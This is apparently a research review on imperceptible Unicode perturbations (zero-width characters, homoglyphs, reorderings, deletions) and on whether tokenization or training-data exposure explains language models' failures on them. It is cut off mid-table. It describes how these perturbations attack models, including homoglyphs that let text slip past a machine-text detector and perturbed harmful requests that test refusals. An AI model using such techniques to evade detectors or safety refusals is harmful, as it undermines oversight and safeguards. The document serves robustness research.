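# Training-data exposure and language models' vulnerability to imperceptible text changes

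## What imperceptible text changes are and how they reach a model

An imperceptible perturbation is a change to the encoded form of a text that a person reading the displayed text does not notice. Examples include inserting an invisible character between two letters, swapping a Latin letter for a Cyrillic one that looks the same, and storing letters in one order but displaying them in another. A language model processes the stored codes, so these changes alter its input, sometimes a great deal. Spammers and phishers used such tricks before today's language models existed. More recently, researchers have proposed them as a defence against cheating. An exam site would insert invisible characters into a problem so that a student who pastes it into a chatbot gets a worse answer.

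There are several competing explanations for why models fail on such text. One is that the training data was too clean and uniform to contain these changes, so the model never learned to handle them. Another is that the problem lies in tokenization, the step that splits text into the units a model processes. A third is that failures mostly reflect a lack of general ability, and that a capable enough model can read kinds of text it never saw in training.

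### One displayed text, many encodings

Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode Standard, which nearly all software now follows, assigns each character a unique number, called a code point, from the 1,114,112 available. The standard's chapter on its design, the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, distinguishes characters from glyphs, the shapes that a font draws on the screen. Only characters have codes, and codes and shapes do not correspond one to one. In most fonts, the Latin "o", the Cyrillic "о" and the Greek omicron look the same. Unicode gives them separate code points because they belong to different scripts and because many older encodings already distinguished them.

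Characters can also be stored in a different order from the one in which they appear on screen. Unicode text is stored in "logical order", roughly the order in which someone typed it, and display software works out the visible arrangement. The two orders match in plain English but differ when an English sentence contains a name in Hebrew script, which runs right to left. The standard includes invisible control characters for cases where the software would otherwise display the text in the wrong order.

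A single displayed text can therefore have many encodings. Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) call this the visualization gap in *When Vision Fails*. Their experiments add accent marks to ordinary words. These changes fall just outside the definition of imperceptible because readers see the marks, though they can still read the text. In a survey of 200 people, over 90% correctly judged whether a comment was toxic in each of the six examples that the tested models got wrong.

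### Four classes of imperceptible change

The usual classification comes from Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, who sorted imperceptible perturbations into invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions.

An invisible character takes up no room on the screen. The experiments used the zero-width space, the zero-width joiner and the zero-width non-joiner. Each one adds an extra item to the input, and it is more disruptive inside a word than between words because it can also split the word into pieces.

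A homoglyph is a character that looks the same as another but has a different code. Replacing a letter with a homoglyph adds no characters to the text, but the altered word no longer matches the one the model learned in training.

Reorderings exploit the control characters that Unicode provides for setting text direction in Arabic and Hebrew. An attacker stores the letters of a word in a shuffled order and surrounds them with control characters that make the screen display them in the correct order. The model receives the shuffled letters and the control characters.

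Deletions rely on control characters such as the backspace. If a text contains an extra letter followed by a backspace, software that applies the backspace displays neither, but the model receives both. A carriage return can hide a whole word, so "Hello" followed by a carriage return and "Goodbye World" appears on the screen as "Goodbye World". Deletions are awkward to use because most programs do not copy deleted text to the clipboard. The attacker therefore has to send the characters to the model directly and cannot rely on a victim to copy and paste them.

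Boucher and colleagues tested these changes on five open-source models and three commercial services. The tasks were translation, toxic-content detection, named-entity recognition, sentiment analysis and textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). A single change could significantly reduce a vulnerable system's performance, and three could break most systems. On IBM's toxic-content classifier, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions lowered performance by up to 75%. These figures describe a deliberate attack, in which an evolutionary search chose where to put each change. A stray zero-width space would presumably do less harm. The figures are also dated, since the systems were specialised translators and classifiers that predate current chat models.

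Invisible characters had no effect on three of the systems, those for toxic content, named entities and sentiment. Boucher and colleagues suggested that either the training data had contained such characters or the tokenizers discarded them. They thought the second explanation was more likely for the toxic-content classifier. It is also more likely for the other two, which were built on the language model BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT, because BERT's standard tokenizer deletes zero-width characters before it splits the text. The result is therefore probably not evidence for the exposure hypothesis.

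The four classes are still used to test models newer than the systems Boucher and colleagues tried them on. The software tool garak, which probes language models for weaknesses, now applies all four to harmful requests to check whether a model still refuses.

### From codes to tokens

Before a model receives a text, software encodes each code point in UTF-8 as one to four bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a zero-width space three. The tokenizer then groups the bytes into tokens, the units in the model's fixed vocabulary.

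Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as follows. To build the vocabulary, the developer splits a large collection of text into bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the learned merges in the same order. As a result, frequent strings become single tokens, while rare strings stay in pieces. A character with no token in the vocabulary stays as raw bytes, which is known as byte fallback.

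Byte fallback marks a real difference from many older systems, which replaced anything outside their vocabulary with one generic "unknown" token. Once that happens, a zero-width joiner and a Cyrillic letter are indistinguishable, and no amount of cleverness in the model can recover which was which. With byte fallback the information survives. Whether the model can use it is another matter, because some of the tokens concerned may be under-trained, meaning that the training data rarely or never contained them. (A few models do without merges and work on bytes throughout.)

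A tokenizer normally encodes the word "the" as one token, but its vocabulary also allows [th, e], [t, he] and [t, h, e], which decode to the same three letters. The single-token version is the canonical tokenization, the one the tokenizer always produces, and the others are non-canonical. If an invisible variation selector follows each letter, it separates that letter from the next, so the merges that build "the" can no longer apply.

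| Input | Bytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "the", canonical | 3 | 1: [the] |
| "the", letter by letter | 3 | 3: [t, h, e] |
| "the" with a selector after each letter, one token per selector | 15 | 6: [t, ?, h, ?, e, ?] |
| The same text, with each selector left as raw bytes | 15 | up to 15 |

The byte counts assume four-byte selectors, which make up 240 of the 256 in Unicode. The six-token version comes from *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* by Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), who devised the exam-site defence mentioned above. Their experiments also separate the selectors' two effects, which are breaking words into letters and filling the input with foreign tokens. They tested models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, under several conditions. The figures are percentages of correct answers. The Qwen3 row is for the model without its extended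 "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-Reasoner has no score for letter-by-letter tokens.

| Model | Normal | Letter by letter | 1 selector per character | 2 selectors | 3 selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 91.4 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | – | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |

Qwen3-30B's score drops by less than three points when the input loses its whole-word tokens, and by another 48 when one selector is added per character. Broken words alone therefore do not explain the failure, at least in this model. However, the selectors also double the length of the input, and Zhuo and colleagues found that models do worse on longer perturbed inputs.

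A homoglyph disrupts the text less. The word "bank" in Latin letters is four bytes and usually one token. Replacing its "a" (U+0061) with the Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) makes the word five bytes long, and a tokenizer will split it into something like [b, а, nk] instead of using the token for "bank". The pieces are all common, since the Cyrillic letter occurs in practically every Russian sentence, but that letter hardly ever appears between a Latin "b" and a Latin "n" in the model's training data.

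Even so, the effect on a small model can be considerable. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tests look-alike characters (homoglyphs) on a detector of machine-written text based on RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT. The detector caught all the unaltered samples. When homoglyphs replaced 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, 13% of the samples escaped detection. At 20% replacement, 41% escaped, and further substitutions made no difference. The paper attributes this to homoglyphs turning common tokens into "rare or unknown ones". For RoBERTa, "rare" must be the more accurate word, because its tokenizer works from bytes and so rarely needs an unknown token.

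### What the same characters are for

These characters all have legitimate uses, which determine where they appear in a model's training data. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* lists the main uses. Persian requires the zero-width non-joiner between some letters that would otherwise join, such as those between the prefix and stem of the verb for "I want". In Indic scripts, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner select particular forms of consonants. The zero-width space marks possible line breaks in languages written without visible spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer. Direction controls keep Arabic and Hebrew legible when numbers or Latin words are mixed in. A variation selector picks one of several shapes for the character before it, such as the colourful emoji version of a symbol or a regional form of a Chinese character.

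A model trained on a broad sample of the web has therefore probably been exposed to many non-joiners, nearly all of them between Persian letters or in similar contexts. It has also been exposed to the emoji selector after emoji, but rarely to either character between the "t" and the "h" of "the". The gap between ordinary use and use in perturbed text is even wider for variation selectors as a group. By August 2026 only about 40 of the 256 had any standardized or registered use, and Zhuo and colleagues drew theirs at random from the whole set, so most of the selectors in their perturbed problems had no ordinary reason to appear in any text. A claim about exposure needs to specify whether it means exposure to a character anywhere or in a particular context.

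The legitimate uses of these characters also complicate the obvious remedy, normalization, which means rewriting text into a standard form before the model receives it. *Data interference* (2025) summarises Unicode's four normalization forms, which determine, for example, whether "ü" is stored as one character or as a "u" plus a separate mark. None of the four turns a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a" or removes a zero-width joiner, so a defender has to do more. Boucher and colleagues suggested stripping a set list of invisible characters and mapping rare homoglyphs to their common counterparts. As a general defence, they also tested rendering the text as an image and reading it back with character recognition. This stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack on a translation model and most of the homoglyph attacks, but lowered translation scores on clean text by 6.2%.

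The Unicode Consortium warns that removing every joiner and non-joiner can also erase distinctions that matter to readers of Indic scripts. If a developer cleans a training collection this way, the model is never exposed to these characters in training.

### What counts as a failure

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then uses much less data to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A perturbation can defeat what the model learned in one stage without affecting what it learned in the other. Calling a model "vulnerable" to imperceptible changes can mean at least three things.

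A model may be unable to read the altered text. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) looked for homoglyphs with this effect. It reports that popular chat models recognise many look-alikes and restore the original character, but fail to recognise others, including a variant of the digit "7" that people read easily but Google's Gemini did not recognise. The test was to ask the model about the character, which is strict because a model that cannot name an isolated symbol may still guess it correctly from the surrounding words. Llama3.1-70B, which scored 10% on arithmetic problems with one selector added per character, comes close to being unable to read a whole text.

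A model can also read the text but answer worse. DeepSeek-Reasoner, whose score fell six points under the same treatment, plainly understands most of the problems. In cases between these extremes, the two failures are hard to tell apart from scores alone. Zhuo and colleagues partly separated them by sorting Qwen3-30B's answers according to whether the model first wrote out a clean version of the problem. When it did so correctly (22% of cases), it solved 93% of the problems, about its normal rate. When the clean version contained errors (45%), it solved 28%. This suggests that much of the drop came from misreading and that the model could still do the arithmetic, though the problems it restated correctly may have been easier.

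The remaining possibility is that the model reads the text well enough but no longer behaves safely. For example, it might answer a request for instructions to build a weapon that it would refuse in ordinary encoding. This failure does not show up in accuracy scores, and better reading can make it worse, since a model must understand a harmful request to fulfil it. Measuring it requires a baseline refusal rate on ordinary input, because the failure is a drop from that rate in a model that still understands the request. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), every model variant that the researchers re-evaluated refused at least 97% of 200 harmful requests under canonical tokenization.

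### Typos and odd tokenizations as stand-ins

Much of the evidence concerns two other ways of disturbing a text, which are easier to study and work partly by the same mechanism.

Character noise consists of small visible edits, such as typos and dropped or swapped letters, and it affects tokens much as imperceptible changes do. According to *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), 18 language models lose performance along nearly the same curve under word-level noise, but their curves diverge under character-level noise. The paper's explanation is that a character edit makes the tokenizer re-split the surrounding text, which disturbs the token sequence far more than a missing word does, and that each tokenizer splits text differently. Character noise is an imperfect stand-in for imperceptible changes because typos are common in web text. A model's tolerance for "teh" is therefore little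 evidence of its tolerance for a character that almost never occurs between English letters.

Non-canonical tokenization, by contrast, leaves the string unchanged and alters only how it is split into tokens, for example by feeding the model [t, h, e] instead of [the]. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares the canonical split with random splits and with single characters. Since every version decodes to the same string, any difference in the output must come from the tokenization. A standard tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, so a model trained with one has been trained on almost no other splits of the words it knows. This makes non-canonical tokenization a clean test of whether a model can read forms it was not exposed to in training. Every token is still an ordinary one, so the model has no foreign codes to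 ignore. Someone typing or pasting text into a chatbot cannot produce such input, because it requires control over the tokens themselves.

The two stand-ins may be more similar than they look. Zheng and colleagues found that models process text tokenized in unusual ways as though it contained misspellings. Base models captured the meaning but imitated the supposed misspellings, and their output degenerated into nonsense, while post-trained models answered fluently.

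How closely odd tokenization or character noise resembles an imperceptible change depends on the class of perturbation. An invisible character inside a word changes how the word is split into tokens and also adds a foreign token, but odd tokenization reproduces only the changed split. Character noise is a closer match for reorderings and deletions, because in those cases the model receives shuffled or surplus letters, along with some control characters.

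## The view that models fail on what they rarely saw in training

The exposure hypothesis is that models fail on perturbed text because their training data contained too little of it. This loose version is hard to test because almost any result can be made to fit. It combines at least three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

The frequency claim is that the more often a kind of perturbed text occurs in training, the less performance a model loses on it. It predicts that, of two otherwise identical models, the one trained on far more English words with a zero-width joiner inside them will read such words better, up to the point where further examples no longer help.

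The diversity claim is that training on many kinds of perturbation works better than training on few, for the same total amount of perturbed text. The weak version, that a model trained on homoglyphs and joiners will handle both, is close to trivial. The strong version is that the benefit transfers to kinds of perturbation missing from the training data. For example, a model trained on homoglyphs, joiners and typos should do better on reorderings, which it never saw, than a model trained on typos alone. The strong version matters more in practice because nobody can list every kind of perturbation in advance.

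The supervision claim is that perturbed text helps only when the right output follows it. A translator trained on misspelled German paired with correct English learns to translate correctly despite the misspellings. Pre-training offers no such pairs, and on a page full of invisible characters the next token is often another invisible character. Such a page might teach a model to write perturbed text but do little to improve its ability to read it. But a model that recognises a half-finished "the" with variation selectors between its letters will better predict the "e", so ordinary pre-training should also teach some reading. If the claim is right, the same perturbed passages should help more when followed by a clean restatement or a correct answer than when followed by more perturbed text.

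*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that exposure can teach a model to write invisible characters. The technique is meant to let writers prove that a developer trained on their work. The researchers hid sequences of invisible characters in documents, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on a collection containing them, and prompted each model with the first part of a sequence. With only 40 marked documents, 4% of the collection, the models produced the hidden remainder at rates above 28% per document. Each document repeated its sequence roughly ten times and training passed over the collection three times, for a total of only about 1,200 presentations. However, the experiment tested memorisation, and a model that has learned to produce invisible characters may be no better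 at ignoring them.

### Origins in machine translation

The hypothesis is older than chat models. Translation systems of the 2010s were trained mostly on clean text and failed on text with typos. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, wrote that developers rarely trained systems to handle typos and would "hope that the relevant noise will occur in the training data".

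Earlier that year, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, studied models that label the grammatical form of each word. Accuracy on English fell from about 95% to about 80% when the test text contained swapped letters, randomly replaced letters or scrambled words. Training on the same kind of noise brought it back above 90%. The type of noise mattered more than the exact amount. German models trained with 10%, 20% or 30% of letters replaced performed much alike. Training on swapped letters improved accuracy on scrambled words by about 10% but slightly lowered it on replaced letters, while training on replaced letters helped with both of the other types.

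Every noisy sentence in these experiments came with the correct label or translation. Heigold and colleagues considered whether a faithful system should translate corrupted German into corrupted English, and decided it should not. Because the early studies always used correct supervision, they cannot show how much it contributed.

Belinkov and Bisk tested transfer more thoroughly by training the same translation model on different kinds of noise and evaluating each version on all of them. The figures below are BLEU scores for French-to-English translation, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The human errors came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history.

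| Training text | Clean test | Scrambled words | Keyboard typos | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled words | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scrambled words and typos | 39.2 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| All three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

These results support the weak diversity claim but not the strong one. Training on two artificial kinds of noise raised the score on human errors by barely a point over clean training, and training on scrambled words made the model worse at handling typos. In the three-way mix (last row), each kind of noise took up about a third of the sentences, yet the model scored only three or four points below the versions trained on one kind throughout. When exposure is this high, cutting it by two thirds lowers the score only slightly.

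Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 human errors in German for an explanation. About a third were words spelled as they sound, and another third were words with missing letters. The researchers' artificial noise included neither type of error.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained models on text that left 60% of words unchanged and randomly deleted, inserted, substituted or swapped letters in the rest, with each type of change applied to 10% of words. They tested the models on human errors that were not in the training data. On German text with errors in 39% of words, the training raised the translation score from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the loss caused by the errors. It recovered about 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech. Translation of clean text hardly got worse.

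This looks like the transfer that Belinkov and Bisk failed to find, though including the relevant kind of noise seems to have mattered more than the number of kinds. In German, training on deletion alone added 4.9 points, insertion 2.5 and swaps 1.6, while substitution took away 0.5. Training on all four together added 10.9, more than the sum of their separate effects. That could reflect either the variety of noise or the amount, since the single-noise models trained with 10% of words altered and the full mix with 40%. A model trained on insertion, substitution and swaps but not deletion scored 15.0, below the 17.4 of the model trained on deletion alone, despite three times as much noise.

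The benefit was also limited to typos. On posts from Reddit, the same training lowered scores by half a point in one direction of translation and raised them by half a point in the other. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that misspellings are a small part of what makes such posts unusual. A French user who writes "catho" for "catholique" is using slang, which a model can't learn from random letter noise.

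Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, found that fewer papers on the subject appeared after large language models arrived, and that new methods were lacking. They attributed this to the cost of experimenting on such models. The translation studies are still useful because the researchers controlled all the training data, but the models were small and were trained from scratch on a single task.

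### How an unfamiliar token fails

For current models, the hypothesis has a more specific mechanism. A model stores a vector of numbers, called an input embedding, for each token in its vocabulary and looks it up whenever the token appears in the input. Let e be one token's vector and L the model's prediction error on a batch of training text. If the token does not appear in the input, L does not depend on e, so the gradient ∂L/∂e is zero and the model learns nothing from the batch about how to read that token. Only weight decay, a routine training step that shrinks parameters slightly, can still change e. The vector of a token that never occurs therefore keeps its random starting value or shrinks towards zero. A rare token gets some updates, but *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) describes them as too few.

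In models with separate input and output vectors, training affects the output vectors differently. Each step lowers the scores of all tokens except the correct one, so the output vectors of tokens that are never correct all move in a similar direction.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used both effects to find under-trained tokens without access to the training data. In models with separate input embeddings, they looked for unusually short ones. In models that share one set of vectors between input and output, they looked for vectors pointing the same way as those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens, one at a time, and counted a token as confirmed if the model still gave it a probability below 1%. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. For OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public,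 their measures tracked the number of times each token occurred in that data across ten orders of magnitude.

Developers often reuse an old tokenizer on new data, which creates something close to a natural experiment. Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX-20B, which trained on the same collection as its tokenizer. They confirmed 178 in OLMo, which uses practically the same tokenizer but trained on different data. They also confirmed the best-known glitch token, " SolidGoldMagikarp", in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, whose tokenizer both models reuse. These models differ in other ways, but the pattern is good evidence that models fail on single tokens they rarely saw in training.

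*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) repairs faulty tokens by replacing each with other tokens that spell the same bytes, leaving the model unchanged. One model mistook "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a game about building forts, but gave a relevant answer when the input was split into more familiar pieces. Across ten models, this method fixed 85% of the faulty tokens, compared with 58% for GlitchEdit, which rewrites the token's embedding, and 71% for GlitchCleaner, which attaches a small trained module to the model. So in most cases the model could already handle the string and failed only when it was encoded as that one token.

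Their definition of a faulty token is much wider than Land and Bartolo's. It includes any token that the model fails to repeat or spell, or whose letters it fails to count. These tokens made up between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary. A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters, so many of these tokens are presumably not under-trained. The method also works only on tokens that have an alternative spelling. On Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the faulty tokens had none, because they were already short units or single bytes.

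### Whether invisible characters are unfamiliar tokens

Whether an invisible character such as the zero-width joiner is comparable to the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" depends on the character and the tokenizer. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) compared 14 tokenizers and found that some give a zero-width character its own token, some split it into three byte tokens, and some delete it. Li and colleagues found that an invisible character often adds at most one token, fewer than an emoji adds. Invisible characters therefore don't always become byte tokens. When they do, the bytes indicate what other text the model could have learned them from.

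| Character | Bytes (hexadecimal) | Where else these bytes occur |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic "а" | D0 B0 | Nearly all Russian text |
| Zero-width joiner | E2 80 8D | E2 80 also begins curly quotation marks and dashes |
| Emoji variation selector | EF B8 8F | After many emoji |
| Variation selector 17 | F3 A0 84 80 | F3 A0 also begins the tag characters in a few flag emoji |
| Backspace | 08 | Almost nowhere |

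The joiner is also common in emoji, where it combines several symbols into one, such as a family. *Assessing Emoji Use in Modern Text Processing Tools* (2021) took test cases of this kind from real tweets. The comparison with glitch tokens therefore fails for the joiner and the emoji selector, because these tokens are familiar from training and only their place inside an English word is new.

The comparison is more plausible for the 240 four-byte selectors that supplied most of the noise in the exam-site experiments. These selectors begin with the byte F3, while most emoji begin with F0 9F, so exposure to emoji does not help with F3. That byte appears in text mainly in the flags of England, Scotland and Wales and in private-use characters such as icons in special fonts. Some tokenizers cannot represent every byte, and no amount of exposure can help with a character that needs a missing one.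 According to Land and Bartolo, StarCoder2's tokenizer has no token for F1 and substitutes an end-of-text marker. *TokEval* (2026) describes three tokenizers that lack some byte values because they were built from English-only samples and the software creates byte tokens only for values it finds in the sample.

Deletions fit the glitch-token account best, at least in older models. Land and Bartolo found that in GPT-2, every ASCII control character except the line break looked untrained, including the carriage return, which can hide a whole word.

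For homoglyphs and joiners, by contrast, the claim has to be that models fail on combinations of tokens they rarely saw. But unfamiliar combinations of familiar tokens do not always cause trouble. Zhuo and colleagues call text split into single letters "uncommon during pretraining", yet Qwen3-30B lost less than three points on it.

### How often a character occurs, and how often inside a word

An invisible character can make up a tiny share of the training data and still appear many times. If it accounts for one in every billion tokens in a collection of 15 trillion, it appears 15,000 times. That is more than ten times the number of presentations from which Li and colleagues' models learned to reproduce a hidden sequence.

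Suppose that one occurrence in a hundred falls inside an English word, and that these occurrences are spread across words in proportion to word frequency. "The" makes up about 5% of the words in English text, and a word like "bank" perhaps 0.01%.

| Where the character occurs | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|
| Anywhere | 15,000 |
| Inside any English word | 150 |
| Inside "the" | 7.5 |
| Inside "bank" | 0.015 |

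All these inputs are assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. If all 15,000 occurrences fell inside English words, "bank" would still get only one or two. Exact repetition is extremely unlikely when the selectors vary. A three-letter word with a random selector after each letter has 256³ forms, nearly 17 million, and a whole arithmetic problem has more than any corpus could hold.

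So no model can learn perturbed words one by one from the web. If exposure helps, the model must learn a general pattern from some words, such as "ignore this character between letters", and apply it to others. The relevant number in the table is then 150, which could be enough or far too few, depending on how readily the model generalises.

Real occurrences would also be clustered. A single spam page with a joiner in every word could supply all 150. This may help a model learn the pattern, because a model that detects it early in the page can better predict the rest.

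### What corpus cleaning removes

How often perturbed text appears in a training corpus depends on what its builders remove. For most large web corpora, they start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and clean the text in several steps that affect perturbed text in different ways.

Unicode repair fixes text that software has decoded wrongly. The widely used library ftfy also deletes stray control characters such as the backspace, but it keeps joiners and direction controls because some languages need them. Such repair would remove some deletion perturbations but leave most invisible characters and reorderings in place.

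Language filters work on whole documents. Google's C4 corpus kept only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English. A page with an invisible character after every letter contains hardly any recognisable words and would probably fail such a test, while a page with one homoglyph per paragraph would pass. Quality filters also tend to exclude heavily perturbed pages. CCNet, a pipeline from Facebook's researchers, scores pages by how well a model of Wikipedia text predicts them, and heavy perturbation makes any page harder to predict. The filtered corpus therefore probably contains some lightly perturbed text but very little of the densely perturbed text that researchers use in attacks.

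Deduplication may keep or remove perturbed copies of a page, depending on how it matches text. If a builder removes only exact copies, a copied page with one hidden character added stays in the data. Looser matching treats a lightly perturbed copy as a duplicate and keeps only one version. CCNet ignores accents and punctuation when it compares paragraphs, so it would remove a copy that differs only in added accent marks.

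Filtering training data can also leave gaps in a tokenizer's vocabulary. To exclude computer code, C4's builders dropped every page containing a curly bracket. Altıntaş and colleagues note that the tokenizer of T5, the model they built C4 for, cannot represent curly brackets. Conversely, a tokenizer built from web text where the typo "teh" is common may give it its own token.

Li and colleagues found that invisible characters survived six standard data-cleaning pipelines, those of C4, CCNet, the Pile, RedPajama, Dolma and FineWeb. This is evidence against the simplest version of the exposure hypothesis, in which routine cleaning removes such characters. It does not show whether densely perturbed text would also survive, because the characters were in short clusters between the words of otherwise normal prose, which document filters were unlikely to reject.

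Processing sometimes also adds invisible characters. Land and Bartolo found vocabulary entries in Cohere's Command R models that combined the English flag with invisible tag characters. They traced these to an open-source Wikipedia parser that converted pictures of flags into emoji. *Data interference* reports that a program for analysing text collections attached a zero-width space or a word joiner to four emoji.

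None of this shows how often perturbed text appears in a finished corpus. Li and colleagues inserted the characters themselves, so their test measures how well the characters survive, not how many come from the web. The token counts for OLMo come closer, since they cover every token in the first pass through the training data, including those that encode invisible characters. But a count of single tokens does not record which characters appear on either side. Testing the frequency claim requires searching the text of an open corpus to count how many zero-width joiners appear between two English letters and how many between two emoji.

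## The view that tokenization causes the failure

According to the tokenization hypothesis, models fail on perturbed text because an edit that is tiny to a reader can greatly change the tokens the model receives. Even a full count of the characters in a corpus would not capture this effect. If the hypothesis is right, the rarity of such text in training is not the main problem, and a model whose input encoding changes less under small edits should cope with typos and invisible characters that were absent from its training data.

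### How one character disturbs a whole word

Altıntaş and colleagues found that most of the tokenizers they compared split the misspelling "capitall" into [capit, all]. This removes the token that carried the meaning and introduces "all", a common word unrelated to cities. An invisible character in the middle of "capital" would break up the word in a similar way.

The input embeddings of "capit" and "all" don't show that together they resemble "capital". *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "assignment", which had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with its pieces "assign" and "ment" (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated). The model may still recover the meaning, because later layers routinely combine the pieces of rare words, but those layers then have to compute what a single token's embedding would have provided.

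Chai and colleagues also altered the questions in four standard tests of knowledge, arithmetic and programming. Models generally did better when the researchers shuffled whole tokens than when they shuffled or corrupted the characters inside words. Shuffling tokens disrupts the sentence, but each token is still one the model learned in training.

### Deleted words and replaced characters

The most detailed evidence is in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, in which Tao, Friedland and Kong either deleted a share of the words in a text or replaced the same share of its characters at random. They tested nine embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors so that similar sentences have nearby vectors, and 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They scored the embedding models on how well their similarity ratings matched human ones, and the language models on how little the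 noise changed their next-token predictions.

An embedding model's score falls roughly as e^(−kε), where ε is the share of the text corrupted and k is the model's decay rate. The nine models' decay rates ranged from 1.41 to 1.57 for deleted words and from 5.68 to 8.70 for replaced characters. Every model kept between 87% and 89% of its clean score when 10% of words were deleted, and between 51% and 63% when 10% of characters were replaced.

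The same contrast was weaker among the language models. Their curves differed from one another by about 2.0% under word deletion and 4.8% under character replacement, compared with 2.2% and 14.2% for the embedding models. Even under character noise, the choice of language model explained less than 5% of the variation in the response.

The proposed cause is the number of tokens each edit changes. One replaced character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, depending on the tokenizer, and one deleted word changed 1.0 to 1.7, a ratio of roughly two or three to one. At a 10% rate, character noise changed 6 to 10 times as many tokens in total as word deletion. The total gap is larger partly because replacing 10% of characters affects more than 10% of words, about 41% if each word has five letters (1 − 0.9⁵).

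The researchers then varied the disturbance directly by corrupting the same number of characters in longer runs, which affected fewer words. As the runs grew from 1 character to 12, the number of changed tokens halved and the spread between the embedding models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. Models that shared a tokenizer also behaved more alike, though such models often share a developer and training methods too. Even so, BGE-base and E5-large, which are both built on BERT, had different decay rates under character noise (8.7 and 7.2).

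Finally, Tao and colleagues gave the same training to three models with ordinary tokenizers and to CANINE, which reads single characters. Replacing 10% of characters lowered CANINE's score by 30% and the others' by 47% on average, while deleting words affected all four about equally. This is good evidence that tokenization matters, but reading characters avoided only about a third of the loss. Some of the remaining loss must come from letters that the noise destroyed, which no tokenizer can restore. Invisible characters destroy no letters, so tokenization could account for a larger share of the loss they cause.

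### What a short training recipe changed

Another experiment in the same study is harder to explain by tokenization alone. It used eight encoders (models that turn text into vectors rather than continuing it), including BERT and RoBERTa, pre-trained in six different ways. Before further training, their decay rates under word deletion ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. The researchers then trained each encoder for 5,000 steps on 50,000 pairs of sentences, teaching it to give similar vectors to a sentence and another that follows from it. Afterwards, all eight rates lay between 1.41 and 1.57, the same range as for the nine embedding models. The spread between the curves fell from 14.3% to 2.8% under word deletion, but only from 29.7% to 13.0% under character noise.

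Each encoder kept its tokenizer throughout, so a given error disturbed the same number of tokens before and after the training. But the training changed how much that disturbance reduced performance. Training therefore affects robustness separately from tokenization, even if tokenization explains why the encoders still differed under character noise.

This does not quite support the exposure hypothesis, however, because the recipe added no noise to the text. The encoders presumably learned to keep a sentence's vector stable when the wording changes, and this also helped when words were missing. The "before" curves are also a problem, because they show how noise affects a task the models could barely do. Encoders such as BERT judge sentence similarity poorly until they are trained for it.

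### The same text, split differently

Non-canonical tokenization splits a text into different tokens without changing its letters, so damaged letters can't explain any drop in performance. Earlier work had found that instruction-tuned models mostly tolerate it in English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi tested three such models in 27 languages on six benchmarks, splitting the text either into a random valid sequence of tokens or into single characters. The table gives the average relative drop, so a fall from 80% to 60% correct would count as 25%.

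| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

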